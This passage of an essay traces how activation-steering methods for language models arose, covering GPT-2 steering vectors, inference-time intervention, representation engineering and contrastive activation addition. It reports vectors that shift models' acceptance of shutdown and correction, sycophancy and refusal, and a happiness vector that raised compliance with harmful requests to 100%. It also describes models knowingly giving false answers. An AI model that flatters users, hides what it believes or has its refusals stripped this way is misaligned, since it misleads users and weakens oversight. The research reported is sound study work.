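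Turner also made a wrong forecast. He gave a 75% chance that a wedding vector would stop working if he added only part of it, such as the first 800 of its 1,600 numbers, because he expected the shortened vector to point in a completely different direction. But the number of wedding words rose fairly smoothly as he included more of the vector.

A reader with experience in high-dimensional geometry replied that this was to be expected. If a vector's length is spread evenly over its 1,600 numbers, then keeping half of them leaves half of its squared length. The cosine of the angle between the shortened vector and the original is then

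√(800/1600) ≈ 0.71

which is an angle of 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The shortened vector is therefore still much closer to "wedding" than to almost anything else. Here existing mathematics could have corrected the forecast, but it entered the discussion only after the experiment. It also leaves one result unexplained: on one of the six prompts, 70% of the vector produced more wedding words than the whole.

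Some vectors still gave readable text at much larger coefficients than others, and the team wrote that it did not know why. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector gave readable text at a coefficient of 2,000. A vector made from "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", added at the same layer, reduced GPT-2 XL's output to fragments at 100.

Part of the answer lies in the design of GPT-2. Before each attention step and each MLP step, the model rescales the vector at every position to a standard size, an operation called LayerNorm. If h is the original activation and v the steering vector, then for a large coefficient α

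LayerNorm(h + αv) ≈ LayerNorm(v)

Once α is large enough, the original content of that position has practically disappeared, so raising α further makes almost no difference. This explains why 2,000 need not be worse than 200, but not why 100 was too much for the wedding vector.

One reader guessed that the difference between the two wedding sentences is unnatural because both suggest much the same kind of speaker, since someone who denies talking about weddings constantly probably talks about them a lot. Another guessed, based on the LayerNorm argument, that a huge coefficient does little harm if later positions do not need what it overwrites. The second guess fits both cases, since the anger vector covered two positions near the start of a long prompt, whereas the wedding vector covered six of the eight tokens in "I went up to my friend and said". But it explains only two examples, both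 of which people had already seen.

### Did shard theory lead to the method?

Turner's group called itself Team Shard, after shard theory, the view that trained agents have several goals, each switched on by context, rather than one overall goal. Julian Schulz, who commented on the GPT-2 work, put the theory's argument for steering roughly as follows. A network's weights hold its general way of behaving, while its activations hold information about the current situation. If an agent had one permanent goal, that goal would be in the weights, and editing activations could change only what the agent takes its situation to be. If it has several goals that depend on context, which one is active is a fact about the current situation. That information should be in the activations, so editing them could switch goals.

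Turner added the conditions that the network must already contain the machinery for the desired goal, that some direction must activate this machinery without disturbing much else, and that some pair of inputs must differ mainly along that direction. He thought shard theory made such a direction likely, but the theory did not specify which pair of inputs to use. He called choosing the pair the big problem.

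A forecast based on shard theory also succeeded in the maze. Before the project, Turner had proposed testing whether the mouse is more likely to choose cheese that is close to it in a straight line, even when the walking distance is the same. The team found this effect, which would not occur in an agent that only weighed the reward against the number of steps. The team also expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese when the decision was far from the top-right corner, but its main statistical model showed the opposite. However, both forecasts concern how the network behaves by itself, not what happens when someone subtracts a vector.

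One argument against crediting shard theory is that the experiment did not need it. People had already edited faces and sentences by subtracting vectors, without any view about goals, and Turner named the "truth vector" work as his inspiration. The results do not clearly favour shard theory either. The team's initial explanation, a general motivation to seek cheese, sounds most like a shard, but it failed. Grietzer's successful explanation concerns the agent's information about the cheese, and an agent with a single goal would also ignore cheese it could not detect.

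A reader of Turner's account made the same point about the top-right vector. Suppose that the mouse has one fixed goal, to maximise

x + y + 10 × (1 if it finds the cheese, otherwise 0)

where x and y say how far right and how far up it is. The vector comes from comparing a maze that has a path to the corner with one that does not. Adding it could make the network register a path that isn't there, and the mouse would then head for the corner without any change in its goal. This reading also explains why subtracting the vector does nothing, because there is no path to remove. Another reader disagreed, and suspected that the vector also affects a general pull towards the top right. He suggested repeating the edit in a later layer, where such a pull might be easier to separate from information about the path. Turner replied that, as far as he remembered, the cheese vector did not really work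 in other layers.

Shard theory probably did influence the research. It gave the team a reason to look for several goals inside one network, and Turner a reason to expect that activations could switch between them when colleagues thought this implausible. It also shaped the hopes for language models, and Turner and colleagues still speculate that the method changes a model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities". But a vector that makes GPT-2 write about weddings is weak evidence for any particular theory of goals.

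### The four questions

Theory only loosely suggested the method. Shard theory gave researchers a reason to intervene on activations, but the idea of subtracting activations came from earlier work on vectors, and the step from mazes to language models was an extrapolation.

Turner correctly forecast that something like activation addition would work, but nobody forecast which vectors would fail. The most specific successful prediction about a vector was that it would transfer between mazes with cheese in the same place. That prediction came from a hypothesis Grietzer formed after seeing the edit work.

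Theory did not determine the design choices in activation addition. For GPT-2 XL, Turner and colleagues usually searched coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24. The "Love" vector worked best at layer 6 and a vector for conspiracy theories at layer 23, which led them to a rule of thumb that more abstract properties need later layers. They chose GPT-2 XL because the smaller versions wrote too poorly to show whether the method was working.

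Even the practice of subtracting an opposite prompt came from experience. Early in testing, the team found that paired additions generally worked better than single ones. They suggested that subtracting might remove an offset common to all prompts, an idea that mean-centring later turned into a formula. When a reader asked for evidence, Turner replied that he thought it had not come from the "Love" and "Hate" pair, and he had no experiment ready to cite. The reader then ran a blind comparison of "Love" alone with "Love" minus "Hate". He judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the pair 12 times, and he judged each more coherent 13 times. There were too few trials to settle whether subtraction helped, but they show that it had become a standard step without anyone properly measuring its benefit. The team had not yet tried averaging over several pairs.

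Theory partly explained the result afterwards. When the team released its GPT-2 results in May 2023, it wrote that it was surprised the technique "works at all, let alone so well". In a footnote, it described the available explanations as at best "vague high-level theories", such as the idea that features are linear, or that training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, teaches the network to correct internal errors. The team guessed that nobody held these theories with great confidence.

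It therefore presented steering as evidence for linear directions, which is a reasonable inference. A probe can find a direction that the model never uses, but a vector that changes the output must affect something the model does use. The August paper makes this argument too, but it also introduces the linear view as "our hypothesis". Someone who read only the paper could easily conclude that the hypothesis came first and the experiments were designed to test it.

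## 2023: inference-time intervention and representation engineering

Within five months of the GPT-2 steering results, two other teams published methods for editing a language model's activations, and both gave more explicit reasons than Turner's team had. Kenneth Li, who had earlier edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, believed that language models hold information about what is true that does not show up in their answers. Andy Zou and colleagues at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and several universities drew on neuroscience to argue that researchers should study whole patterns of activation instead of single neurons.

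### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied Meta's language model LLaMA using TruthfulQA, a test made of questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the output of each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in each attention step of a transformer. They were surprised to find that some heads' outputs clearly differed between true and false answers. The best probes classified answers correctly about 83% of the time, but only about 30% of the answers LLaMA wrote were correct.

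The team wanted to close this gap. However, the two figures come from different tasks. The probes judged whether a given answer was true, which guessing gets right about half the time, whereas LLaMA had to write its own answers to misleading questions. The probes do show that the activations contain information about truth, but the 53-point difference overstates how much of it LLaMA failed to use.

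The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on questions followed by answers labelled true or false, and record each head's output at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head and rank the heads by the probes' accuracy.
3. For each of the top 48 heads, compute the difference in means between true and false answers.
4. As the model writes, shift the output of these heads along this difference at every token.

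If z is a head's output, u the direction of the difference rescaled to length one, and σ the standard deviation of the head's outputs along u, the shift is

z′ = z + 15σu

The smallest LLaMA has 1,024 heads, so the edit changes fewer than 5% of them directly.

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, inference-time intervention raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 32.5% to 65.1%. Answers had to be informative because a model that always declined to comment would never say anything false. With the same 300 or so labelled examples, the method did better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than putting a few good answers in the prompt. It worked reasonably well in combination with prompting. Shifting the activations further made answers more truthful but less helpful.

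### Why the best probe gave a worse direction

Li's team tried two steering directions for each head, the difference in means and the direction that the probe had learned to use for telling true from false. The difference in means steered better. If truth were a single direction and the probe had found it, the probe's direction should have done at least as well. A reader of Li's announcement found the size of the gap surprising and took it as further evidence that the directions probes find often have little influence on a model's output.

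Elementary statistics gives one reason for the gap. Suppose that true and false answers differ by 1 on each of two numbers, but that the second number has ten times the standard deviation for unrelated reasons. If the variation is independent and normally distributed, the best linear classifier gives the second number only 1/100 of the weight it gives the first, because weight is proportional to the difference divided by the variance. The difference in means gives both the same weight. An edit along the classifier's direction therefore barely changes the second number, even if later layers use it. Researchers could have learned from this calculation that the best classifier might not give the best steering vector, but they could not have used it to predict which direction would steer LLaMA better.

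The strength of the edit is harder to derive. If the aim is to move an activation from the "false" group to the "true" group, the natural distance is the gap between their averages. When the two groups form bell curves of equal width and a probe separates them with 83% accuracy, that gap is at most about two standard deviations. Li's team moved the activations by 15 standard deviations. A larger push may be necessary when most heads stay unedited, but the team found the strength by trying a range of values rather than deriving it, and chose the number of heads the same way.

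Another reader doubted that the method worked by bringing out hidden knowledge. After looking through the steered answers, this reader thought much of the gain came from style, since the answers were humbler, more focused on facts and better at avoiding the traps in the questions. The vector might make the model write like a careful person even if the model had no clean "truth" direction, and Li's team had not claimed that it had one. The score was also imprecise, because a fine-tuned GPT-3 judged the answers, and the reader estimated that it misjudged perhaps 10 to 20% of them.

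Still, the idea that models contain correct information that doesn't appear in their answers led to this method. Li described the method as a version of contrast-consistent search that intervenes on the model. Collin Burns and colleagues had introduced that search in 2022 to find a direction for truth without labels, by looking for one that treats statements in a logically consistent way. The idea gave Li's team a reason to rank heads by how well their activations distinguish true statements from false ones. It also implied that some edit should make answers more truthful, and one did, although nobody published a prediction of how large the effect would be. But the team chose the direction, the number of heads and the strength by experiment, and the idea is only one of two plausible explanations for the result.

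### The case for studying whole patterns of activation

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a disagreement in cognitive neuroscience. On the Sherringtonian view, thinking results from circuits of connected individual neurons, while on the Hopfieldian view it results from patterns of activity across large populations of neurons. Researchers can treat each of these patterns as a point in a space. Zou and his colleagues saw circuit analysis, which traces a model's behaviour to particular attention heads and neurons, as the counterpart of the Sherringtonian view. They wanted to develop a counterpart of the Hopfieldian view, which they called representation engineering.

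Zou and his colleagues had several arguments against explaining networks purely through circuits. Finding a circuit takes a lot of manual work. Even where a low-level description is possible, it may not be useful, just as people don't usually try to understand a computer program by reading its assembly code or a person's psychology by tracking neurotransmitters. Changing one small mechanism in a complex system can also have unexpected effects elsewhere, which is why safety engineers usually start with the system as a whole. Finally, some networks keep working when researchers remove entire layers, which they considered incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

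The practical arguments were good in 2023. Researchers had found circuits for narrow tasks, such as identifying the indirect object of a sentence, but people worried about safety wanted to know about honesty and power-seeking. The argument based on removing layers is weaker, because a network may contain several circuits that do the same job. The team did not reject circuit analysis, and wanted some research to start from circuits and some from representations.

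These arguments give reasons to look at whole patterns, and so support a guiding picture, but none of them predicts what an experiment on activations will find. The picture was also less new than the paper suggests. The paper states that the Hopfieldian view "currently has no analogue in machine learning", yet its review of earlier work covers arithmetic on word vectors, directions in image generators and probes for concepts.

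### Reading a concept from activations

The team's basic procedure is linear artificial tomography, a name that alludes to brain scans. To find a direction for happiness, for example, a researcher would do the following:

1. Collect short scenarios, and put each into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of happiness in it. The template ends just before the model would state the amount.
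2. Record the activation at the last token.
3. Group the scenarios into pairs, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and rescale each difference to length one.
4. Find the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. This is the "reading vector".

The researcher scores a new scenario by taking the dot product of its activation with the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. For a behaviour such as honesty, the researcher instead tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, and compares its activations on the same statements under the two instructions.

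An advantage of principal components over a difference in means is that nobody has to say which scenario in a pair is happier. Swapping the two only reverses the sign of their difference, and the differences still spread out along the same line. But the method normally subtracts the average difference first, which can remove the concept when the pairs have a fixed order. For example, the differences (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), where the first number is the concept, have an average of (2, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), which contain nothing of the concept. For pairs with a known order, Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every second difference. This gives (2, 0.5) and (−2, 0.5), and subtracting their average leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which vary only along the concept.

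The reading vectors often worked well. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the usual method picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The largest LLaMA-2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 29.9% this way, slightly less than the smallest, with 7 billion. With a reading vector for truthfulness, the largest model scored up to 69.8%. Zou and colleagues conclude that the model knowingly gives answers it considers false, which they call dishonesty. However, it scored 59.2% when they asked it to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, which closed about three quarters of the gap without reading any activations. For the model with 13 billion parameters, one of the three reading vectors did slightly worse than asking.

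### Controlling a model

The team tested several ways to make the models more truthful on the same questions. The simplest was to add the reading vector. Another was to run each question twice more, once with instructions to answer truthfully and once with instructions to answer untruthfully, and add the difference between the two sets of activations (the "contrast vector") to the model's activations for that question. This takes more than three times as much computation, so the team also trained a small set of extra weights to produce a similar shift in activations, a method called LoRRA. For comparison, the team included its own variant of activation addition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

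| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition (variant) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The paper's headline result, a gain of 18.1 points, comes from the contrast vector, which does not use a principal component. This method is much closer to activation addition, but it computes a new vector for every question and adds it at several layers. LoRRA could have used the reading vector as part of its training target, but the team set that term's weight to zero. Taking a principal component, the step that most distinguishes the team's reading procedure from simple subtraction, therefore contributed nothing to the paper's two best results on this test. On the smaller model, the reading vector gained only 3.1 points, compared with 2.7 for activation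 addition.

### Which choices came from neuroscience

The Hopfieldian view does not favor principal components over a difference in means, since both give a direction in the space of whole activations. Zou and colleagues preferred principal components because they need few or no labels, and they hoped to extract concepts from models that might one day know more than the people labelling the data. That is a serious reason, but it does not come from neuroscience and does not always apply. When the researcher has told the model to be honest in one run and dishonest in the other, the prompts already sort the activations into two groups, so a difference in means needs no extra labels. The reading procedure also used some labels, to choose the best layer and to decide which end of the direction means more of the concept.

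In the team's own comparison, the alternative, the difference in means, did best overall. The team computed five directions for how pleasant a situation is and tested whether each could classify scenarios, whether adding it changed the model's text, and whether removing it made classification worse. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, classified best but hardly changed the text. "Love" minus "Hate" did well on the first two tests, but removing it hardly worsened classification. Principal components did well on all three. The overall result agrees with what Li's team had found in attention heads, and neither team had derived it beforehand.

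Neuroscience had more influence on how the team tested its methods than on how it built them. The team compared removing a direction to lesion studies, in which researchers look at what an animal or person can no longer do after brain damage. It also proposed restoring a removed direction to see whether the ability returns, as geneticists do in rescue experiments. Without tests like these, the team might have picked logistic regression for its high accuracy and ended up with a vector that barely steers.

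The team read activations at the last token because a language model learns to predict the next word, so the information it needs for an answer should be there. Experiments confirmed this, but there were exceptions. When a prompt included a misleading opinion about how happy a scenario was, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 67.8% with the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% with the token for "happiness".

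The team also worked out one of its edits from a simple argument. Adding a vector for "harmful" should make a model treat every request as more harmful, including innocent ones. To avoid this, the team pushed each activation further towards whichever side it was already on:

h′ = h + sign(h·v)v

Under a standard jailbreak, the chat model Vicuna refused 65% of harmful requests without an edit, 78% with plain addition and 84% with this rule. On ordinary prompts, it followed 94% of harmless instructions without an edit, 86% with plain addition and 88% with the rule. This matches the argument's prediction that the rule would do less harm than plain addition, though the loss shrank only from 8 percentage points to 6. The argument relies only on a direction for harmfulness and the formula for addition, not on a view about brains.

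"Representation Engineering" chose layers and coefficients for the contrast vector by testing them on a small set of examples. For LoRRA, it edited only earlier layers in the smaller model because later ones were unstable.

Zou and colleagues also did not predict some of their most striking results. Adding a vector for happiness raised a LLaMA-2 chat model's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 100%. They call this result surprising, though they point to psychology experiments in which people in a good mood complied more readily. They could not test whether sadness reduces compliance, as the analogy implies, because compliance was already zero. In another experiment, they tried to stop a model from reciting famous quotations. A vector computed from quotations reduced exact recitation from 89.3% to 47.6%, but one computed from the opening lines of books reduced it further, to 37.9%.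 The framework does not explain why the less closely matched examples worked better.

### Similar methods within a few months

Turner's team released its GPT-2 results in May 2023, and Li announced *Inference-Time Intervention* on the Alignment Forum on 11 June. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the same paper under its earlier title, credits Li's team with independently developing a similar method. Turner's team wanted to understand the goals of trained agents and had shard theory in mind, while Li's team wanted models to give the true answers that their activations seemed to contain. Both arrived at adding a difference in activations, so neither shard theory nor the idea that models have hidden knowledge was necessary for finding the method.

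It is harder to say whether the teams needed the looser idea that directions carry meaning, because both had it. They also had the same earlier examples of vector arithmetic, and models whose activations anyone could easily record and edit. They may even have had a common inspiration, since Turner mentioned earlier work on a "truth vector" and Li built on contrast-consistent search. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that neither team's particular theory was important, but only weak evidence that the looser idea was unimportant.

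Representation engineering should not count as a third independent discovery, because Zou and colleagues cite Turner's posts, use activation addition as a baseline and include "Love" minus "Hate" among the directions they compare. They gave a new justification, drawn from neuroscience, for a kind of edit that others had already published. It is unclear from the paper whether they had this justification in mind before their first experiments.

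By December 2023, Jorgensen and colleagues were treating all three methods as close relatives. They suggested that Zou's reading procedure, like activation addition, might work partly because subtraction removes the shared offset. In the formula behind mean-centring, x = αf + b + noise, subtracting one activation from another cancels the offset b:

x₁ − x₂ = (α₁ − α₂)f + noise

Zou's team had reported that pairing the activations could improve its results, but based this on experiments. This short derivation explains the improvement and could have predicted it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a 2025 survey, defines representation engineering as locating a concept with contrasting pairs of inputs and then modifying the model's internal representations. That definition fits the other two methods just as well.

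The similarity ends with the choice of where and how strongly to edit:

| Method | Examples behind each vector | Where the edit goes | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | One pair of prompts | One layer, first few positions | Coefficient of 5 for "Love" |
| Inference-time intervention | About 300 labelled answers | 48 attention heads, every position | 15 standard deviations |
| Contrast vector | Two instructions, applied to each question | 8 or 10 layers | Coefficient of 0.25 |

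The strengths are in different units, so they are not directly comparable. Each team tuned its own version on its own task. A shared theory of where a model stores a concept and how far to move it would have given them a reason to edit similar places, or at least to explain why they did not.

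## 2023 to 2024: averaging many contrast pairs

Turner and colleagues computed each steering vector from a single pair of prompts, so the vector also captured any incidental differences between the two. In the summer of 2023 Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky, began averaging over thousands of pairs. She was studying sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) extended her approach to seven behaviours. The conference version (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, a leading venue for language processing research. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes the method as the standard way to reduce sycophancy.

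### The first sycophancy vectors

Panickssery began with single texts. When she mixed activations from "I am vegan, I like animals, I like nature" into the prompt "My favourite food is", Meta's first Llama model named a veggie burger. She writes in *Activation adding experiments with llama-7b* that she first looked for good layers with "a trial-and-error approach" and then automated the search.

*Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people describe themselves and ask for the model's opinion. The base version of Llama 2 processed each question twice, once followed by the answer the person would like and once by the other answer. The differences in activations at layer 29 of 32 were then averaged over 5,000 such pairs.

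This experiment also tested an idea about how models represent truth. The questions asked for opinions, so they had no correct answers. If a model has one picture of the facts and departs from it to please people, a vector computed from opinions should also affect its answers about facts. Panickssery argued that there would be no reason to expect this effect if the model had many separate pictures, none of which was its best guess. Subtracting the vector improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA, and adding it made them worse.

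The result favours the single picture, but she published the argument together with the result, so the argument does not count as a forecast. Style may also explain part of the effect. When she asked where fortune cookies come from, the model answered "of course, China" with the vector added and said that nobody knows for sure with it subtracted. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to draw out false answers, so hesitation often helps. The effect was small when the team later tested a chat model with two-option questions. Correct answers got an average probability of 0.60 without an edit, 0.62 with the vector subtracted and 0.57 with it added.

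It took several attempts to find a good layer. In *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, Panickssery turned to the chat version of Llama 2, tried layers 21 to 28 and judged the results by hand. Most layers from 10 to 20 had no significant effect in a small test, but layer 15 did, and she did not know why. In a further test on this model, layers 28 to 30 had no effect. The team's announcement in January 2024 used layer 15, and the paper used layer 13 for most of its tests. The base and chat models may differ, and the tests did too, but no one had argued for any of these layers in advance.

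### Pairs that differ in one letter

Contrastive activation addition works as follows:

1. Take a question with two possible answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. For example, a question might ask whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks.
2. Run the model on the question followed by the letter A, and again on the question followed by the letter B. Record the activation at the letter each time.
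3. Subtract the activation for the opposite answer from the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour, and average these differences over all the questions.
4. When the model answers a user, add this average, multiplied by a coefficient, at one layer and at every position after the user's prompt.

If a(q, letter) is the activation at the letter after question q, then for n questions the vector is

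v = (1/n) × sum of [a(q, matching letter) − a(q, other letter)]

The team used between 290 and 1,000 questions per behaviour and kept 50 others for testing. The table shows results for the Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters, using coefficients of −1 and +1. Each number is the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. In the last two columns, the model also received a written instruction to show the behaviour, such as "You are myopic and only care about immediate short-term reward."

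| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added | Instruction only | Instruction and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
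| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Most of these effects are large, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy, the behaviour that had started the project. The same happened in the 7-billion-parameter model, where sycophancy fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Panickssery and colleagues nevertheless write that the method consistently steers multiple-choice answers for all seven behaviours.

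The vector alone had a stronger effect than the instruction alone for four of the seven behaviours, and combining them gave the highest score for five. For refusal, adding the vector to the instruction slightly reduced the score. Panickssery and colleagues concede that better instructions might have been more effective, but they count this in favour of steering because it needs no manual search for prompts. However, steering did need a search over layers and coefficients. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises Panickssery and colleagues' method for ignoring how much of a behaviour the model already shows.

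The vectors' effect on free text is more impressive because they came from single letters. GPT-4 rated the smaller model's answers to open questions from 0 to 10. The average score for preferring immediate reward was 1.65 without an edit, 4.38 with the vector added and 0.20 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the scores were 0.58, 1.26 and 0.26, so here the vector worked in both directions, though most answers still showed little sycophancy. Refusal scores hardly changed, staying between 4.60 and 4.62.

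The team also used two-option questions from a test called MMLU to check whether steering damaged the larger model's general knowledge. The model gave correct answers an average probability of 0.63 without steering and 0.57 to 0.65 with it, which the paper describes as no significant effect. But guessing would give 0.50, so the drop to 0.57, which happened when the team subtracted the vector for making things up, removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

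### Was it better than fine-tuning?

Alex Turner, who wrote the January announcement, reported that steering increased sycophancy more than fine-tuning on the same data did. In his team's experiment, the unedited smaller model gave sycophantic free-text answers 8% of the time. Fine-tuning one layer to choose sycophantic answers raised this to 12.5%, adding the vector raised it to 22%, and doing both raised it to 32.5%.

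In the paper's wider comparison, fine-tuning increased the behaviour in free text more than the steering vector did for five of the seven behaviours. The vector did better only for immediate reward and sycophancy. The sycophancy result is doubtful because the fine-tuned model picked the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the multiple-choice test questions, so the training had not worked even on the type of question it used. Panickssery and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalise from multiple-choice questions to free text.

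### The reasons for each change

The paper says that using hundreds of diverse pairs reduces noise in the vector. The announcement credits Panickssery with the idea of computing vectors from a dataset of pairs, but averaging was not new. Li's team had already used differences in means to steer attention heads, and White had used them on images of faces.

Anthropic had published its questions in multiple-choice form, so the data already included answer letters. The paper's reason for keeping this format is that the two texts in a pair then differ by only one token, so everything else should cancel. Panickssery found a further reason after she had seen the format work. In *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets*, she writes that she "did not a priori predict" such a strong sycophancy signal. She then had the model continue the text after each letter and found that the continuation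 usually justified the given answer, even when the model would normally have chosen the other one. Before the letter, nothing in the text determines whether the answer will be sycophantic. At the letter, the model has to prepare to justify that answer, so much of the relevant information should be in the activation there.

Activation addition lined up a sequence of vectors with the first tokens of the prompt, while averaging at the answer letter produces a single vector that can be added at every position after the prompt. Adding the same vector everywhere after the prompt amounts to changing one constant in the model, which, as Turner pointed out, requires no extra computation when the model runs. The drawback is that the edits accumulate, and Panickssery and colleagues suggest that adding the vector at fewer positions might allow stronger steering before the text deteriorates.

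The team chose the layer by testing all of them. The best was layer 13 in the smaller model and usually 14 or 15 in the larger one. In a plot of the smaller model's activations, refusing and complying answers suddenly separated into two groups at layer 10. This suggested where steering might begin to work, but not where it would work best or stop working. When the team added the layer 13 vector at other layers, it worked even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The team suggests that the model may have already used the relevant information by then. They tested every layer with the same coefficient and acknowledge that a different coefficient at each layer might have changed the ranking.

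### What averaging can and cannot remove

The reason for averaging is textbook statistics. Suppose that each pair's difference contains the wanted direction with a length of 1, plus unrelated noise, at right angles to it, with a standard deviation of 2. If the noise is independent from pair to pair, averaging over n pairs reduces its standard deviation to

2 / √n

With one pair, the noise is typically twice as large as the signal, and the vector is about 63 degrees off the intended direction. With 400 pairs, the noise is a tenth as large as the signal, and the angle falls to about 6 degrees. Halving the noise again would take 1,600 pairs. This is a good reason to use hundreds of pairs instead of one, but a weaker reason to collect thousands.

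The same arithmetic helps settle a dispute about whether the pairs need to match. A reader of Panickssery's August post suggested that subtracting within pairs makes the method efficient because the content of each question cancels. Turner replied that another team had also succeeded with examples drawn independently. The two points are compatible because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the pairing doesn't matter as long as both groups contain the same questions. If the questions differ, their content adds noise, but averaging reduces that too.

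Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the pairs share, however many pairs are used. Panickssery found one such bias when her sycophancy vector made the model more likely to choose A over B even in neutral questions. If the sycophantic answer were A in 60% of the pairs and B in 40%, for example, the vector would contain 0.2 times the difference between the activations for the two letters. She recommended randomising the letters, which cancels this bias on average.

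Another bias is harder to remove. In Panickssery's data, the sycophantic answer always agrees with the person, so the vector may represent agreement in general as well as agreement with falsehoods. With the vector subtracted, the chat model denied that all positive numbers are positive, although it also got this question wrong without the subtraction. Panickssery noted that reducing sycophancy sometimes caused factual errors by making the model more disagreeable. *Playing Devil's Advocate* similarly reports that the standard sycophancy vector, unlike some others, reduces accuracy when the user is right. Adding thousands of similar questions would not help, nor would adding cases where the person is right and the sycophantic answer is still to agree. The data would need to include pairs in which the answer that agrees with the person is not the sycophantic one.

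The noise argument also does not explain why adding the average changes the model's behaviour, because it would hold equally well if the vector had no effect on later layers. Some later papers offered proofs that the difference in means is the best direction under certain assumptions, and others found that the method often fails on individual inputs.

### Mean-centring

Averaging also does not remove the offset common to all activations, which Jorgensen and colleagues remove by mean-centring. Suppose this offset has a length of 10, and fantasy stories add a component of length 1 at right angles to it. The average activation on fantasy stories is about 6 degrees from the offset and 84 degrees from the fantasy direction, however many stories it includes.

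Ole Jorgensen made the argument in August 2023, four months before the paper, in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023). He wrote that subtracting an opposite prompt lacked a principled justification, and suggested that it removed the offset but could also add a second effect. If "Love" and "Hate" are not exact opposites, for instance, "Love" minus "Hate" would mean both more love and less hate. Subtracting the model's average activation would remove only the offset. He said that he had not yet tested this systematically.

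In the paper, the team looked up which words best matched the average activations on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL. Without centring, all three genres had the same top words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the fantasy vector matched "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports vector matched "victorious". The offset had hidden the differences between genres. In a toxicity test, a centred vector from loving texts also worked better than an uncentred one and better than "Love" minus "Hate".

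The argument was less useful for predicting how much centring would help. Most of the gain in accuracy on the six small tasks in GPT-J came from two of them, naming capitals and translating English into French, and the other four improved only slightly. The offset at a given layer is the same for all six tasks, so it cannot explain this difference by itself. Perhaps the model represents some tasks more strongly than others. The size of the offset also did not predict which layers would gain, so a useful further test would be to compare GPT-J, which has a large offset, with Llama 2, which has a much smaller one. The paper left a closer study of the link between the offset and the gains to future work.

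### How far theory guided the two methods

The formula for mean-centring came from theory, but the choice of layer and strength did not. For contrastive activation addition, theory provided only a reason to average, which came from statistics rather than an account of how networks work. It did not predict which behaviours would respond to steering.

Turner made some forecasts, but he did not derive them from a theory. He predicted that steering would beat few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains examples of the behaviour. He shared this prediction with only a few people and barely specified how to judge it. In the discussion of *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, a reader pointed out that sycophantic examples increased sycophancy in the larger model more than the steering vector did. Turner agreed that his prediction seemed false for increasing sycophancy, but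 thought it was true for reducing it. Panickssery conceded that she had not optimised the examples for either purpose. She had also instructed the model to be honest in every run, which may have distorted the comparison.

Turner also predicted that steering would add to the effect of fine-tuning, which some colleagues doubted. The experiment on increasing sycophancy supported him. The experiment on reducing it was inconclusive, because each method alone had already brought sycophancy down to 1 or 2%, leaving little room to detect a combined effect. He argued that the effects should add up because once fine-tuning has taught a model to always answer A, the model can learn nothing more from that question, but its activations after A and after B still differ, and steering can use that difference. He compared the steering vector to a change of mood that makes a person use existing habits differently,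 but said this picture might be wrong.

Panickssery's explanation of her August results was also tentative. Because an edit at one layer could change sycophancy so easily, she suggested that the model has a central decision point where it weighs pleasing the user against describing reality. But the edit worked at several layers, so she concluded that the model must compute this decision across more than one layer. Her hypothesis did not predict which layers those would be, or whether a larger model would behave the same way. A vector meant to reduce fabrication helped the smaller chat model but gave such erratic results in the larger one that Turner called the graphs "crazy", and he could not say whether the analysis or the method was at fault. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) again tested every layer when it extended the method to the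 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

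## 2023 to 2024: from a refusal circuit to directional ablation

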